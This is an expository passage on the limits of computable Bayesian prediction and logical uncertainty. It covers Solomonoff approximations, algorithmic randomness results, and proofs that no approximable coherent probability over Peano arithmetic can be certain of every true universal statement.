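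The difficulty is finding a class of rules that contains its own best member and plausibly includes every usable method. A mixture of all the computable rules is not computable. The class of rules with semicomputable predictions has no best member, because the construction with 1s and 0s defeats every rule in it. Putnam's simpler construction works again for limit computable predictions and yields a limit computable diagonal sequence. The same happens at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The class of rules based on semicomputable semi-measures does have a best member, but Sterkenburg sees no independent reason to identify this class with the possible prediction methods.

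He also considers how someone would use such a rule. At some point they have to stop improving the estimate and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and has a diagonal sequence. If no program does, being able to approximate the rule does not make it usable. Someone willing to give up computability entirely could instead use a plain mixture of all computable probability measures, which is just as reliable and easier to interpret.

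### Approximations that never agree

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) argues that two common defences of Solomonoff's approach conflict. One objection is that Q depends on the choice of universal machine, and different machines can favour different predictions after the same data. Defenders usually reply that all versions of Q almost surely converge to the same predictions as data accumulate. Another objection is that Q is uncomputable, to which they usually reply that people can use computable approximations.

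But convergence depends on all versions of Q giving probability 0 to the same events. Computable approximations may not have this property, because each gives probability 0 to its own diagonal sequence, while another may give that sequence a positive probability.

The simplest case involves two computable priors. Ann treats the digits as fair coin tosses. Ben gives probability 1/2 to fair coin tosses and 1/2 to "every digit is 0". After ten 0s, Ann still gives probability 1/2 to the next digit being 0, while Ben gives it 2049/2050. Ann always gives "every digit is 0" probability 0. If the stream does consist entirely of 0s, Ben's probability for that hypothesis rises from 1/2 towards 1, so their disagreement grows with more evidence.

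Neth counts any computable probability measure as a possible approximation. His argument therefore shows that some approximations can disagree forever, but it doesn't show that two approximations someone would actually use will do so. One could admit only approximations that give probability 0 to the same events. But then they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff's approach was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

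In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) constructs a diagonal sequence on which a given computable predictor never assigns the correct digit a probability above 5/8. The predictor's log loss is therefore at least 0.67 bits per digit. A universal mixture has bounded total loss on the same sequence, so the gap between their total losses grows without limit.

An approximation that is excellent on average can still do badly on a particular law, because nearly all of its errors may fall on rare laws. Suppose that on streams drawn from a mixture, a predictor's total loss exceeds the mixture's by η bits on average. Suwandi cites a 2026 result by Li and Teng that the predictor's total squared error on a law of weight w is at most of the order of log(1/w) + η/w, and that some laws reach this order. For a law of weight 2⁻²⁰, an average excess of a thousandth of a bit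 makes η/w about 1,000.

### What computable Bayesians can still count on

In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) argue that computable probabilities are a suitable model of realistic Bayesian reasoners. They have recently proved theorems about which data lead such reasoners to agree or to find the truth.

These theorems use algorithmic randomness, which formalizes the idea that a sequence looks typical under a prior. A test is a program that, for each n, lists finite strings whose continuations have total probability at most 2⁻ⁿ under the prior. A sequence fails the test if, for every n, it begins with one of the strings listed for n. It is Martin-Löf random for the prior if it fails no test. For fair coin tosses, one test lists the string of n 1s for each n, and the infinite sequence of 1s fails it.

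In *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) consider computable priors that give every finite record a positive probability. They prove that a sequence is Martin-Löf random for such a prior exactly when the prior's next-digit predictions merge, along that sequence, with those of every computable prior that starts close enough to it. Predictions merge when a standard measure of their difference, summed over all digits, is finite. A prior starts close enough when the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two priors give to the record stays bounded.

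Ann's prior is close enough to Ben's in this sense because she never gives a record more than twice the probability he does. Their predictions therefore merge on every sequence that is random for Ann, but not on the sequence of all 0s.

The guarantee never covers a rule's diagonal sequence. The rule assigns each digit of that sequence a probability of at most 1/2, given the digits before it, so it assigns the first n digits together a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. A program can print these digits for every n, so they form a test that the diagonal sequence fails. The theorem therefore describes agreement among reasoners who share enough assumptions, and Huttegger and colleagues do not claim to offer a universal prior.

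Huttegger and colleagues' other result, in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, is about learning the chances behind the data, such as the bias of a coin. The reasoner starts with a computable prior over the possible chances. Under mild conditions, if the true chances are random for this prior in a slightly weaker sense, due to Claus-Peter Schnorr, the reasoner's probabilities concentrate on them with probability 1.

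For a process with infinitely many possible outcomes, they also find computable priors that learn all of these random chances but fail to learn some computable chances. As with diagonal sequences, a program could completely describe what these priors fail to learn.

A Bayesian who will fail in this way does not expect to. Laplace's rule gives the alternating sequence probability 0, so anyone who trusts the rule is certain that this sequence will not appear. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) regards this as a general defect of Bayesianism, which he says makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". Bayesians must give probability 0 to their own failure to converge to the truth, even on problems where failure is typical.

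One of Belot's examples is whether the digits eventually repeat, as the binary digits of a rational number do. An opponent can defeat any Bayesian on this question, computable or not. The opponent repeats a block of digits until the Bayesian's probability for "the digits eventually repeat" rises above 1/2, then switches to non-repeating digits until it falls below 1/2, and so on. If the probability ever fails to cross 1/2, the opponent continues the current pattern forever, and the Bayesian never comes to believe the truth. Otherwise the probability crosses 1/2 infinitely often, and the Bayesian never settles on an answer.

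Suppose two players take turns adding digits to a sequence. Belot calls a kind of sequence typical if one player can force the result to be of that kind, whatever the other player does. Failure on this problem is typical for Bayesians who are open-minded in a natural sense. In *Pride and Probability* (2024), Zaffora Blando replies by identifying several classes of problems for which convergence to the truth is typical. She also proves that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not.

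## Can probabilities converge to 1 on every true universal statement of arithmetic?

Probabilities cannot converge to 1 on every true universal statement of arithmetic if they are coherent and a program can approximate them. Any such assignment gives some true universal statement a probability of at most 1/100, and checking the statement's instances does not raise that probability.

Gaifman and Snir's improbable law concerned data from an instrument, and those data might follow a pattern the prior had not allowed for. In arithmetic, a program can check any given instance itself, and the obstacle comes instead from sentences about the program's own probabilities.

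### When do instances raise a probability to 1?

Let "all" stand for "for every x, φ(x)", and let Fₙ be the statement that φ holds of all of 0, 1, ..., n. The division behind the no-lowering rule works for a whole run of instances too:

P(all given Fₙ) = P(all)/P(Fₙ),

provided P(Fₙ) is above 0. Since P(Fₙ) never grows with n, the ratio never falls.

The ratio tends to 1 exactly when P(all) is above 0 and P(Fₙ) tends to P(all). The second requirement is the Gaifman condition for this statement. Earlier examples show that either requirement can hold without the other. The even split between "every digit is 1" and fair coin tosses meets both requirements. Laplace's rule satisfies the Gaifman condition but gives "every digit is 1" probability 0. The mixture of the ordinary numbers and the nonstandard model M gives the consistency of PA a positive probability but violates the Gaifman condition.

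Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, turned this into a general theorem about learning. They consider structures in which every object has a name, as every ordinary number has a numeral. A probability can confirm all the universal hypotheses that hold in at least one such structure exactly when

- it satisfies the Gaifman condition for every formula, and
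- it gives a positive probability to every sentence that holds in at least one such structure.

They name the positivity requirement after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen.

The stronger requirement that every consistent sentence have positive probability conflicts with the Gaifman condition. Finitely many of PA's axioms are enough to prove each of C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. The sentence "these axioms hold, but some number codes a proof of 0 = 1" is true in M, so it is consistent. For each n, the version with "some number up to n" is contradictory and so has probability 0. The Gaifman condition then gives the original sentence probability 0 as well.

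Hutter and colleagues also prove that probabilities with both properties exist. They list the sentences that hold in some fully named structure, pick one such structure for each sentence, and give the i-th structure weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are therefore 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. They do not explain how a program could compile the list.

The result is less useful for pure arithmetic than it sounds. If PA's axioms have probability 1, the only model in which numerals name every element is the ordinary natural numbers. A prior of this kind therefore gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 before any evidence. Mercier and colleagues use Tarski's theorem to prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such a prior, so no program can compute one. The obvious compromise is to require probability 1 only for true universal statements.

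### Certainty as the limit of computation

In arithmetic, the convergence rule requires exactly this compromise. A coherent P already assigns probability 1 to every true instance, so checking instances cannot change P(all). P(all) can therefore tend to 1 only if it equals 1 from the start.

A coherent P gives every theorem probability 1 from the start, but no program can compute such a P, even approximately, to within a stated error. Suppose one could, and let S be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the program's estimate of P(S) to within 1/10 is below 1/2". The program computes this estimate in finitely many steps, so PA proves S if the estimate is below 1/2 and refutes S otherwise. Coherence requires P(S) = 1 in the first case and P(S) = 0 in the second, so the estimate is off by at least 1/2 in both cases, which contradicts the assumed accuracy of 1/10.

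*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein et al., 2016) therefore treats coherent probabilities as the beliefs a reasoner might reach by thinking forever. An approximation scheme is a program that takes a number n and a sentence φ and returns a fraction Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. P is *approximable* if the estimates Pₙ(φ) from some approximation scheme converge to P(φ) for every sentence φ. This is limit computability applied to probabilities. At stage n, the program may check more instances, search for longer proofs or do anything else, and nobody needs to know how close its estimates are.

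The question is whether any P combines approximability, coherence over PA, and *universal certainty*, which means giving every true universal statement probability 1.

A good reason to want such a P is that the consistency of a theory is a universal statement. A reasoner with universal certainty would therefore eventually become confident in the consistency of every consistent theory, including the axioms it started from, whose consistency it could not prove.

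### A quick argument that proves something else

A tempting argument against the existence of such a P works up the arithmetical hierarchy. If P gives probability 1 to every true universal statement, it also gives probability 1 to every true Σ2 sentence, since each follows from a true universal statement. If a sentence formed by putting "for every z" in front of a Σ2 formula is true, all its instances have probability 1, so by the convergence rule the sentence does too. Repeating these steps would show that P gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic.

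The diagonal lemma then provides a sentence H equivalent to "the estimates for H do not tend to 1". If H is true, P assigns it probability 1, so the estimates tend to 1 and H is false, a contradiction. If H is false, the estimates tend to 1, but P assigns probability 1 to the negation of H, so they must also tend to 0, which is again a contradiction.

The step that puts "for every z" in front is mistaken because it applies the convergence rule to instances that are themselves Σ2 sentences, which no program can check. The argument refutes the Gaifman condition for formulas of every complexity, but universal certainty only concerns statements with checkable instances. With that restriction, the argument reaches only true Σ2 sentences.

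A correct proof must use coherence, which extends P's certainty about universal statements to what PA derives from them. Certainty about universal statements is not enough on its own, because the one-retraction rule settles on the right answer for every such statement.

### A true sentence with probability 0

Coherence and universal certainty together imply that P gives every false Π2 sentence probability 0. If "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)" is false, then some number n has no matching y. "For every y, not ψ(n, y)" is then a true universal statement, so P gives it probability 1. The Π2 sentence contradicts this statement, so it has probability 0. For example, if some Collatz path never reaches 1, P gives probability 1 to the statement that this path never reaches 1, and probability 0 to the Collatz conjecture.

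True Π2 sentences fare worse than one might expect. Let G be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to

"for every k ≥ 1 and every m, there is an n ≥ m such that Pₙ(G) ≤ 1/k".

For every ε > 0, infinitely many of the estimates for G are below ε. Since a program computes the estimates, G is a Π2 sentence.

Suppose G is false. Then it is a false Π2 sentence, so P(G) = 0 and the estimates of its probability tend to 0. But that makes G true, which is a contradiction. So G is true, and for every k its estimates come within 1/k of 0 infinitely often. Since the estimates converge, their limit is 0, so P(G) = 0 even though G is true.

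The sentence Q, which defeats programs that revise yes-or-no answers, has the same structure as G. P permanently rules out G, even though probabilities allow a reasoner to remain uncommitted on a hard sentence by giving it a value such as 0.3 or 0.6.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a theorem on this question in July 2013, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of reasoning machines. According to the abstract of their write-up, which MIRI announced in *New report*, certainty about true universal statements, "plus some plausible coherence properties", forces "arbitrarily low" limiting probabilities on some short true Π2 statements. A forum discussion of the workshop, *some miri workshop stuff*, quotes a stronger version in which the probability is 0.

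The two versions differ by one quantifier. Let G′ be equivalent to "Pₙ(G′) ≤ 1/100 for infinitely many n". By the same reasoning, G′ is true and its limiting probability is at most 1/100. Smaller thresholds give other true sentences with lower limits, as in the abstract. G combines all the thresholds in one sentence by adding "for every k", so its limiting probability is exactly 0. G is also short, since apart from a few symbols its length depends only on the length of the program that computes the estimates.

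Participants in the forum discussion also asked whether Gaifman and Snir had already proved the theorem in 1982. One thought it unlikely, because Gaifman and Snir assign probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, and no program can approximate such an assignment.

### Why no such probabilities exist

G shows that a P with all three properties would have an unwelcome feature. Another sentence shows that there is no such P.

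For any sentence R, consider two kinds of universal statement about its estimates:

- Low(u): "Pᵥ(R) ≤ 2/3 for every v after u."
- High(w): "Pᵥ(R) ≥ 1/3 for every v after w."

The diagonal lemma provides an R that PA proves equivalent to

"there is a u such that Low(u) holds and High(w) fails for every w below u".

Roughly, R states that the probability estimates for R settle into the range up to 2/3 no later than they settle into the range from 1/3 upward. If the estimates converge, they must eventually stay in at least one of these ranges. There are three cases to check.

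**Low comes first.** In this case, some u satisfies Low(u), and no w below u satisfies High(w). Low(u) is a true universal statement, so P(Low(u)) = 1. For each w below u, High(w) is a false universal statement, and PA can refute it by computing the estimate at a stage where it falls below 1/3. PA therefore proves "if Low(u), then R", so P(R) = 1 by coherence. But Low(u) is true, so the estimates for R stay at or below 2/3 and cannot converge to 1.

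**High comes first.** Suppose some w satisfies High(w) and no u ≤ w satisfies Low(u). High(w) is a true universal statement, so P(High(w)) = 1. PA refutes each of Low(0), ..., Low(w), so any u that satisfies Low(u) must be larger than w, and such a u cannot make R true if High(w) holds. PA therefore proves "if High(w), then not R", and since P(High(w)) = 1, P(R) = 0. But High(w) is true, so the estimates for R stay at or above 1/3 and cannot converge to 0.

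The estimates cannot converge if Low(u) fails for every u and High(w) fails for every w. The first condition means they exceed 2/3 infinitely often, so any limit would be at least 2/3. The second means they fall below 1/3 infinitely often, so any limit would be at most 1/3.

These cases cover every possibility. If Low or High ever holds, let u be the smallest number with Low(u) and w the smallest with High(w), where they exist. Low comes first if u ≤ w or there is no w, and otherwise High comes first. Every case leads to a contradiction, so no approximable, coherent P assigns probability 1 to every true universal statement.

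Suppose a program trying to assign R the right probability estimates 0.5 at every stage. Then Low(0) is true, and there is no w below 0, so R is true and follows from Low(0). Its probability should have been 1. If the program instead raises its estimate to 1 at stage 1,000 and leaves it there, Low(u) fails for every u, so R is false and should have had probability 0. If the program then lowers its estimate to 0 for good at stage 2,000, High(w) fails for every w while Low(1,999) holds, so R is true. The program can keep changing its estimate in this way forever, but then it does not converge.

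R depends on which of two things happens first, a device Rosser used to improve Gödel's first theorem. Gödel and Rosser's sentences concern finite proofs, so a program can eventually recognise whichever comes first. Low(u) and High(w), however, are universal statements, which a program can only assume are true until it finds a counterexample. Universal certainty provides the confirmation that the program cannot, and coherence extends it to R.

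The result extends Jeroslow's theorem to degrees of belief. His theorem already rules out a P that takes only the values 0 and 1, and R shows that allowing intermediate probabilities does not help.

### Does Sawin and Demski's theorem describe anything?

The version of the theorem in *some miri workshop stuff* covers any "logically coherent, approximable" distribution that gives true universal statements probability 1. If these terms have the meanings that Garrabrant, Demski and colleagues give them in a joint paper, then R shows that no such distribution exists, and the theorem is vacuously true.

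The abstract's "plausible coherence properties" could be weaker than full coherence, in which case the theorem may not be vacuous. The argument about G does not use full coherence. It needs true universal statements to have limiting probability 1, false Π2 sentences to have limiting probability 0, and the estimates for G to converge.

A simple rule satisfies these weaker conditions. It gives each universal statement probability 1 until it finds a counterexample. It gives every other Π2 sentence probability 0 and switches to 1 if it finds a proof in PA. If PA proves nothing false, the estimates converge and every false Π2 sentence ends up with 0. G is then true, has no proof in PA, and keeps probability 0, as the theorem implies.

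But this rule treats equivalent sentences differently. It gives probability 1 to "For every x, C(x)", which states that PA is consistent. It gives probability 0 to "For every x there is a y such that y is larger than x and C(x) holds", because that sentence has Π2 form and PA does not prove it. Yet PA proves the two sentences equivalent, since there is always a larger number. Anyone who requires equivalent sentences to have the same probability would reject the rule.

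Whether any distribution is compatible with the theorem depends on how much coherence the theorem assumes. If it assumes full coherence and that every sentence's probability has a limit, no distribution is compatible with it.

### How improbable can a true universal statement be?

A coherent, approximable P must give some true universal statement a probability of at most 2/3. When Low comes first, that statement is Low(u). PA proves that Low(u) implies R, so P(Low(u)) is at most P(R), which is at most 2/3. When High comes first, the statement is High(w), and P(High(w)) is at most 1 − P(R), which is again at most 2/3. This part of the argument about R does not assume universal certainty.

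With more sentences, the figure drops further. The diagonal lemma also works for several sentences at once, so take 200 of them, R₁ to R₂₀₀. For each j from 1 to 200 and each stage u, consider the universal statement

"Pᵥ(Rⱼ) ≤ 1/100 for every v after u".

A program can put all these statements in a single list. Let Rⱼ be equivalent to "the first true statement on the list concerns Rⱼ". PA proves that at most one of R₁ to R₂₀₀ is true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. At least one of them therefore has probability 1/200 or less. The estimates of that sentence's probability eventually stay below 1/100, so at least one statement on the list is true.

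Suppose the first true statement on the list concerns R₇. PA refutes all the earlier statements, because each is a false universal statement. PA can therefore derive R₇ from the first true statement, so that statement is no more probable than R₇. Because the statement is true, the estimates for R₇ eventually stay at or below 1/100, so P(R₇) is at most 1/100, and so is the statement's probability. With 2,000 sentences and a threshold of 1/1,000, the same argument yields a true universal statement with probability at most 1/1,000, and so on.

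A universal statement counts as a Π2 sentence with an unused "there is", so every coherent, approximable P also gives arbitrarily low probabilities to some true Π2 sentences. The low probabilities in Sawin and Demski's conclusion therefore follow from coherence and approximability alone, even if P doesn't become certain about universal statements. Their abstract adds that the sentences are short, whereas the statement about R₇ has to name the stage u, which may be an enormous number.

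### What each way out gives up

Coherent and approximable probabilities are easy to construct if universal certainty is not required. Garrabrant and colleagues start from an earlier algorithm of Demski's that builds a random theory. It begins with the axioms of PA and repeatedly picks a random program, with shorter programs more likely. It treats the program's output as a list of sentences, which it adds to the theory if they are consistent with what the theory already contains and otherwise discards. The probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in the theory. A program can approximate this chance by assuming consistency until it finds a contradiction.

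This process never assigns probability 1 to the consistency of PA. Suppose a 50-bit program prints only the sentence "PA is inconsistent". The process picks this program first with probability at least 2⁻⁵⁰, and accepts the sentence because it is consistent with PA. So the process gives the consistency of PA probability at most 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰. Checking C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on doesn't lower the chance of picking that program, since the sentence it prints is consistent with all of them.

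A weaker requirement than certainty about every true universal statement is that a rule become confident about larger and larger finite ranges. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a modified version of the process does this. If a program can write out a sequence of theorems quickly, finishing the n-th within a number of steps polynomial in n, then the estimate for the n-th theorem *at stage n* tends to 1. One such sequence is "no number up to 2ⁿ codes a proof of 0 = 1", which takes few steps to write but more than 2ⁿ to check case by case. However, n is the number of stages, not the running time, and a single stage may take exponentially long.

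A rule can become confident in longer and longer finite checks of a universal statement without becoming certain of the statement itself, though the two are easy to confuse. Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, proposed an earlier condition of this sort, which also makes a rule confident that PA has no contradiction among proofs up to a growing length. A commenter concluded that the rule must then believe every true universal statement and disbelieve some true Π2 sentence. The commenter withdrew the objection after a reply that the probability of the universal statement may stay bounded below 1 while the probability of the growing finite checks tends to 1.

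**Coherence.** A rule that gives up coherence can keep the other two properties by not carrying its assumptions through to their logical consequences. It gives universal statements, and combinations of them built with "and", "or" and "not", the truth values it currently assumes. It gives every other sentence probability 1/2 until it finds a proof or a refutation in PA, then switches to 1 or 0. These estimates converge for every sentence, and each true universal statement gets probability 1. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation still add up to 1.

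This rule gives R probability 1/2 forever. If PA proved R, the estimates would rise to 1 and stay there, and PA could verify that this makes R false. If PA refuted R, they would fall to 0, and PA could verify that this makes R true. So if PA is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes R. Low(0) is then true, and the rule gives it probability 1. But PA derives R from Low(0), so a coherent rule would have to give R probability 1 as well.

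The argument about R still holds if we weaken coherence only by letting the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to less than 1 (with the gap representing ignorance), because the argument never adds probabilities. It requires only that a sentence have probability 1 if PA derives it from a statement with probability 1, and probability 0 if PA refutes it from such a statement. A rule that meets these two requirements cannot consistently give R any value, whether or not it leaves gaps elsewhere.

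**Approximability for every sentence.** Another option is to keep coherence but assign probabilities to fewer sentences. A rule that covers only universal statements and their combinations with "and", "or" and "not" can give each of them its actual truth value in the limit. Truth values are coherent, and a program that may retract its answers can settle on the right one for every such combination. This option fails once the rule must also cover sentences with one "there is" in front of a universal statement (Σ2 sentences), because R has this form.

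Mercier and colleagues consider limiting priors to sentences of bounded complexity but reject the idea as "draconian". They want a program that can compute the probabilities to any required accuracy, which is a stricter standard than approaching them in the limit. By that standard, the restricted prior could cover only bottom-level statements, so universal statements would not be assigned probabilities.

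One can also keep all the sentences and give up the requirement that a program produce the estimates. A machine that could look up the truth value of any universal statement could run the random-theory process starting from PA together with every true universal statement. Its estimates would converge to a coherent P that is certain of every universal truth. The argument about R does not apply because the estimates now depend on the look-ups, so "Pᵥ(R) ≤ 2/3 for every v after u" is no longer a universal statement whose instances a program can check.

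## How uncomputable must a probability be to get more universal statements right?

No program can compute a probability that is coherent over PA, but a program can approximate one in the limit. If the probability must also assign 1 to every true universal statement, no program can approximate it even in the limit. Such a probability requires one more level of the arithmetical hierarchy, and each further alternation of "for all" and "there is" in the statements requires another. No level is high enough for a probability that assigns 1 to every truth of arithmetic.

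A probability P is Δn if some Δn function takes any sentence φ and any number k and returns a fraction within 1/k of P(φ). The Δ1 probabilities are the computable ones, and the Δ2 probabilities are the approximable ones. A function is Δ(n+1) exactly when a program can compute it using look-ups of whether given Πn sentences are true. P is *definable* if it is Δn for some n.

### Taking the ordinary numbers for granted

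Gaifman and Snir's theory interprets every arithmetical symbol in the ordinary numbers. Mercier and colleagues find this natural. If the swans form an endless list, then "all swans are white" means the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. But this interpretation gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and every falsehood of arithmetic probability 0, and no such P is definable.

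The reason is Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences. If some formula True(y) did, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L equivalent to "True does not hold of the code of L", and L would be true if and only if it were false.

If P assigns 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one, then a sentence φ is true exactly when an estimate of P(φ) to within 1/4 is above 1/2. By Tarski's theorem, no formula can define such estimates, so even a program that could look up whether each Π100 sentence is true could not compute P.

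Mercier and colleagues also argue that fixing the domain implies the Gaifman condition. If the only objects are 0, 1, 2 and so on, then "there is an x such that ψ(x)" holds in exactly those structures where at least one of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), ... holds. They conclude that the existential statement's probability is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that ψ holds of at least one of 0, ..., n.

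This last step assumes that probabilities add up over infinitely many alternatives, but coherence guarantees this only for finitely many. The cited lemma from Gaifman and Snir covers only probabilities that already satisfy the Gaifman condition. A counterexample is a lottery in which exactly one of the tickets 0, 1, 2, ... wins and each has probability 0 of winning. "Some ticket wins" has probability 1, although "one of tickets 0 to n wins" has probability 0 for every n. One can extend this assignment to all sentences so that probabilities still add up for any two incompatible sentences. Lopez-Wild proves in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that no computable probability measure on a space built from countably many basic events behaves like this lottery.

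The gap does not affect pure arithmetic. There, fixing the domain and the meaning of the symbols leaves only one structure, so P assigns probability 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one.

The converse problem is more serious for an approach that keeps the Gaifman condition but drops the fixed domain. Mercier and colleagues prove that if P is coherent over PA and satisfies the condition for every formula, then P again equals truth. The proof works up the hierarchy, as in the attempt that failed for universal certainty alone, but it succeeds here because the condition covers instances of every complexity.

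### Coherence over PA alone

Without the Gaifman condition, a Δ2 probability is possible. Mercier and colleagues use Solomon Feferman's 1960 observation that PA can define a complete and consistent extension of itself. A process builds this extension by accepting each sentence in turn unless it contradicts PA together with the earlier choices. The probability P is 1 for every sentence the process accepts in the end and 0 for all others.

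Which sentences the process accepts depends on their order. Chao and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σ_n-definable theories*, put "PA is consistent" first, so the process accepts it. PA can prove that if PA is consistent, so is the theory the process builds. That theory contains "PA is consistent", so it proves its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem does not apply, because no program can list the theory's theorems. By Jeroslow's theorem, the theory still rejects some other true universal statement.

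Evidence never changes the probabilities of a prior whose only values are 0 and 1, so Mercier and colleagues mix several such priors. For example, if the data are binary digits, one can run the process four times, starting from PA plus each possible pair of values for the first two digits. If the results for 11 and 00 get weight 0.4 each and those for 10 and 01 get 0.1 each, the second digit is 1 with probability 0.5. This rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 if the first digit is 1.

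This prior allows very little learning, though. After two digits, only one of the four theories remains, and it already determines the answer to every other question, including all later digits. Demski's random theory avoids this by mixing infinitely many theories.

Mercier and colleagues also prove that Δ2 is the lowest possible level. The diagonal sentence S already shows that no program computes a coherent P, but their proof uses a different construction, which also works at higher levels of the hierarchy.

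Suppose a program computes a coherent P to any required accuracy. A second program, the path program, goes through all the sentences and chooses each one or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of its choices above 0. At least one option is always available, because the joint probabilities of the earlier choices with each option add up to the probability of the earlier choices, which is above 0. The path program cannot always tell whether a probability is exactly 0, so it computes both joint probabilities more and more accurately until one is certainly above 0, and takes that option.

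The choices form a complete theory. It contains every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0. It is consistent, because contradictory choices would together have probability 0. Now let S′ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the path program rejects S′". The program's run on S′ is finite, so PA can prove its result. If the program rejects S′, PA proves S′, and if it accepts S′, PA refutes S′. Either way the theory contradicts PA, which is impossible.

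Approaching the probabilities from one side would not help. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ), a lower bound on P(not φ) gives an upper bound on P(φ). A program that could approach every probability from below could therefore compute them all.

### Is a limit computable probability any use?

Mercier and colleagues don't think finite beings can use a Δ2 probability, which is computable only in the limit. At any finite stage, nobody knows how far the estimate is from the limit, or whether it is too high or too low. "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile," they write. Conditional probabilities are no easier to use, because they are ratios of Δ2 quantities and so are also Δ2.

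Statisticians also rely on guarantees about the long run, but according to Mercier and colleagues, statistical methods usually come with rates of convergence. For example, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and a poll of 4,000 has about half that. A coherent P cannot have a computable rate of convergence. If a program could compute, for any φ and k, a stage at which the estimate is within 1/k of P(φ), another program could run the approximation to that stage, and P would be computable.

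Lopez-Wild, one of the three authors, defends computability as the right standard in other work. Real reasoners have different limits on memory and speed, but he assumes that none can do more than a Turing machine. If "ought" implies "can", rationality cannot require real reasoners to meet a norm that no Turing machine can satisfy, such as coherence over PA.

The objection to Δ2 probabilities is strongest if the estimates matter only as approximations of the limit. But the estimates may also be good by another standard. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues' modified process becomes confident in each theorem of a quickly generated sequence by a definite stage, even though the distance of its estimates from the limit is unknown.

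Mercier and colleagues suggest weakening coherence instead. A reasoner might only have to be certain of B after learning both A and "if A, then B", rather than know every theorem in advance. They also point out that science needs a richer language than arithmetic, one that can describe real numbers and functions, which would probably make the problem harder.

### Each further level of truth costs one more

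Call P certain of a sentence if P gives it probability 1. For coherent probabilities, the levels are as follows.

| P is certain of every true | No such P is | Some such P is |
|---|---|---|
| bottom-level statement (coherence is enough) | Δ1 | Δ2 |
| Π1 sentence | Δ2 | Δ3 |
| Π2 sentence | Δ3 | Δ4 |
| Πn sentence | Δ(n+1) | Δ(n+2) |
| sentence of arithmetic | definable | not definable |

The last row is Tarski's theorem. The other rows depend on truth being definable for one level at a time, as Salehi and Seraji recall. The formula "y codes a sentence 'for every x, φ(x)', and for every x, φ(x) passes the check" defines truth for universal sentences and is itself Π1. Similarly, a Πn formula defines truth for Πn sentences. The sentence L leads to no contradiction here. If L is equivalent to "L is not a true Π1 sentence", then L can have Σ1 form, and it is true because it is not a Π1 sentence.

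**Δ(n+2) is enough.** The construction starts with PA and every true Πn sentence, then goes through all sentences as before, accepting each one that is consistent with the theory so far. For n = 1, "φ is consistent with the theory so far" means that for every universal statement t and every p, either t is false or p does not code a proof of a contradiction from PA, t, φ and the earlier choices. One t is enough because any finite set of universal statements is equivalent to a single one. "t is false" is a Σ1 condition, so the whole sentence is Π2. A program that can look up whether Π2 sentences are true can therefore build the completion, which makes it Δ3. For larger n, the consistency question is Π(n+1) and the completion is Δ(n+2). Salehi and Seraji carry out this construction, as do Chao and Seraji.

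**Why Δ(n+1) is not enough.** Suppose a program with look-ups for Πn sentences computes a coherent P that is certain of every true Πn sentence. The path program can then use the same look-ups to extract a complete and consistent theory T from P. T contains PA and every true Πn sentence because their negations have probability 0.

Let S′ be equivalent to "the path program, given correct look-ups, rejects S′". The program halts on S′ after finitely many look-ups. PA alone might be unable to prove the results of those look-ups, but T can. If a look-up found a Πn sentence true, T contains that sentence. If it found the sentence false, the sentence has a counterexample, and T proves that it is a counterexample. T can therefore prove every step of the run. If the program rejects S′, T proves S′, and if it accepts S′, T refutes S′. Both are impossible, because T consists of the program's choices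 and is consistent.

The sentence R established this result directly for n = 1. For theories, which correspond to probabilities of 0 and 1, Petr Hájek had already proved it for every n in 1977.

The argument with 200 sentences also works at higher levels of the hierarchy. If a coherent Δ(n+2) probability is certain of every true Πn sentence, it still gives some true Π(n+1) sentence a probability of at most 1/100.

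The table also shows that a definable P can satisfy part of the Gaifman condition. A coherent P satisfies it for all checkable φ exactly when P is certain of every true universal statement, which is possible at Δ3. P satisfies it for all Σ1 formulas φ exactly when P is certain of every true Π2 sentence, which is possible at Δ4. P must be undefinable only if the condition has to hold for every formula.

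### A law that every definable prior rules out

Gaifman and Snir measure a prior's complexity only by the probabilities it assigns to combinations of statements about particular digits, because scientists usually take arithmetic for granted and are uncertain about data.

Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for including arithmetic in the language, because the prior is definable only where arithmetic plays no part. But Gaifman and Snir also prove that definability extends upwards one level at a time. If a prior is computable on data statements, its probabilities for universal laws are Δ2, those for Π2 laws are Δ3, and so on. No formula can define the prior on all sentences at once.

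Even with arithmetic taken as known, Tarski's theorem still has consequences for data. Suppose an instrument prints digits, and consider the hypothesis that the n-th digit is 1 exactly when n codes a true sentence of arithmetic. No formula of arithmetic defines this stream. But once the language has a symbol for the digits, one sentence can describe the stream by how its digits relate to one another:

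- Only codes of sentences have digit 1, and the digit for an equation between particular numbers agrees with calculation.
- A sentence and its negation have different digits.
- "A and B" has digit 1 exactly when A and B both do.
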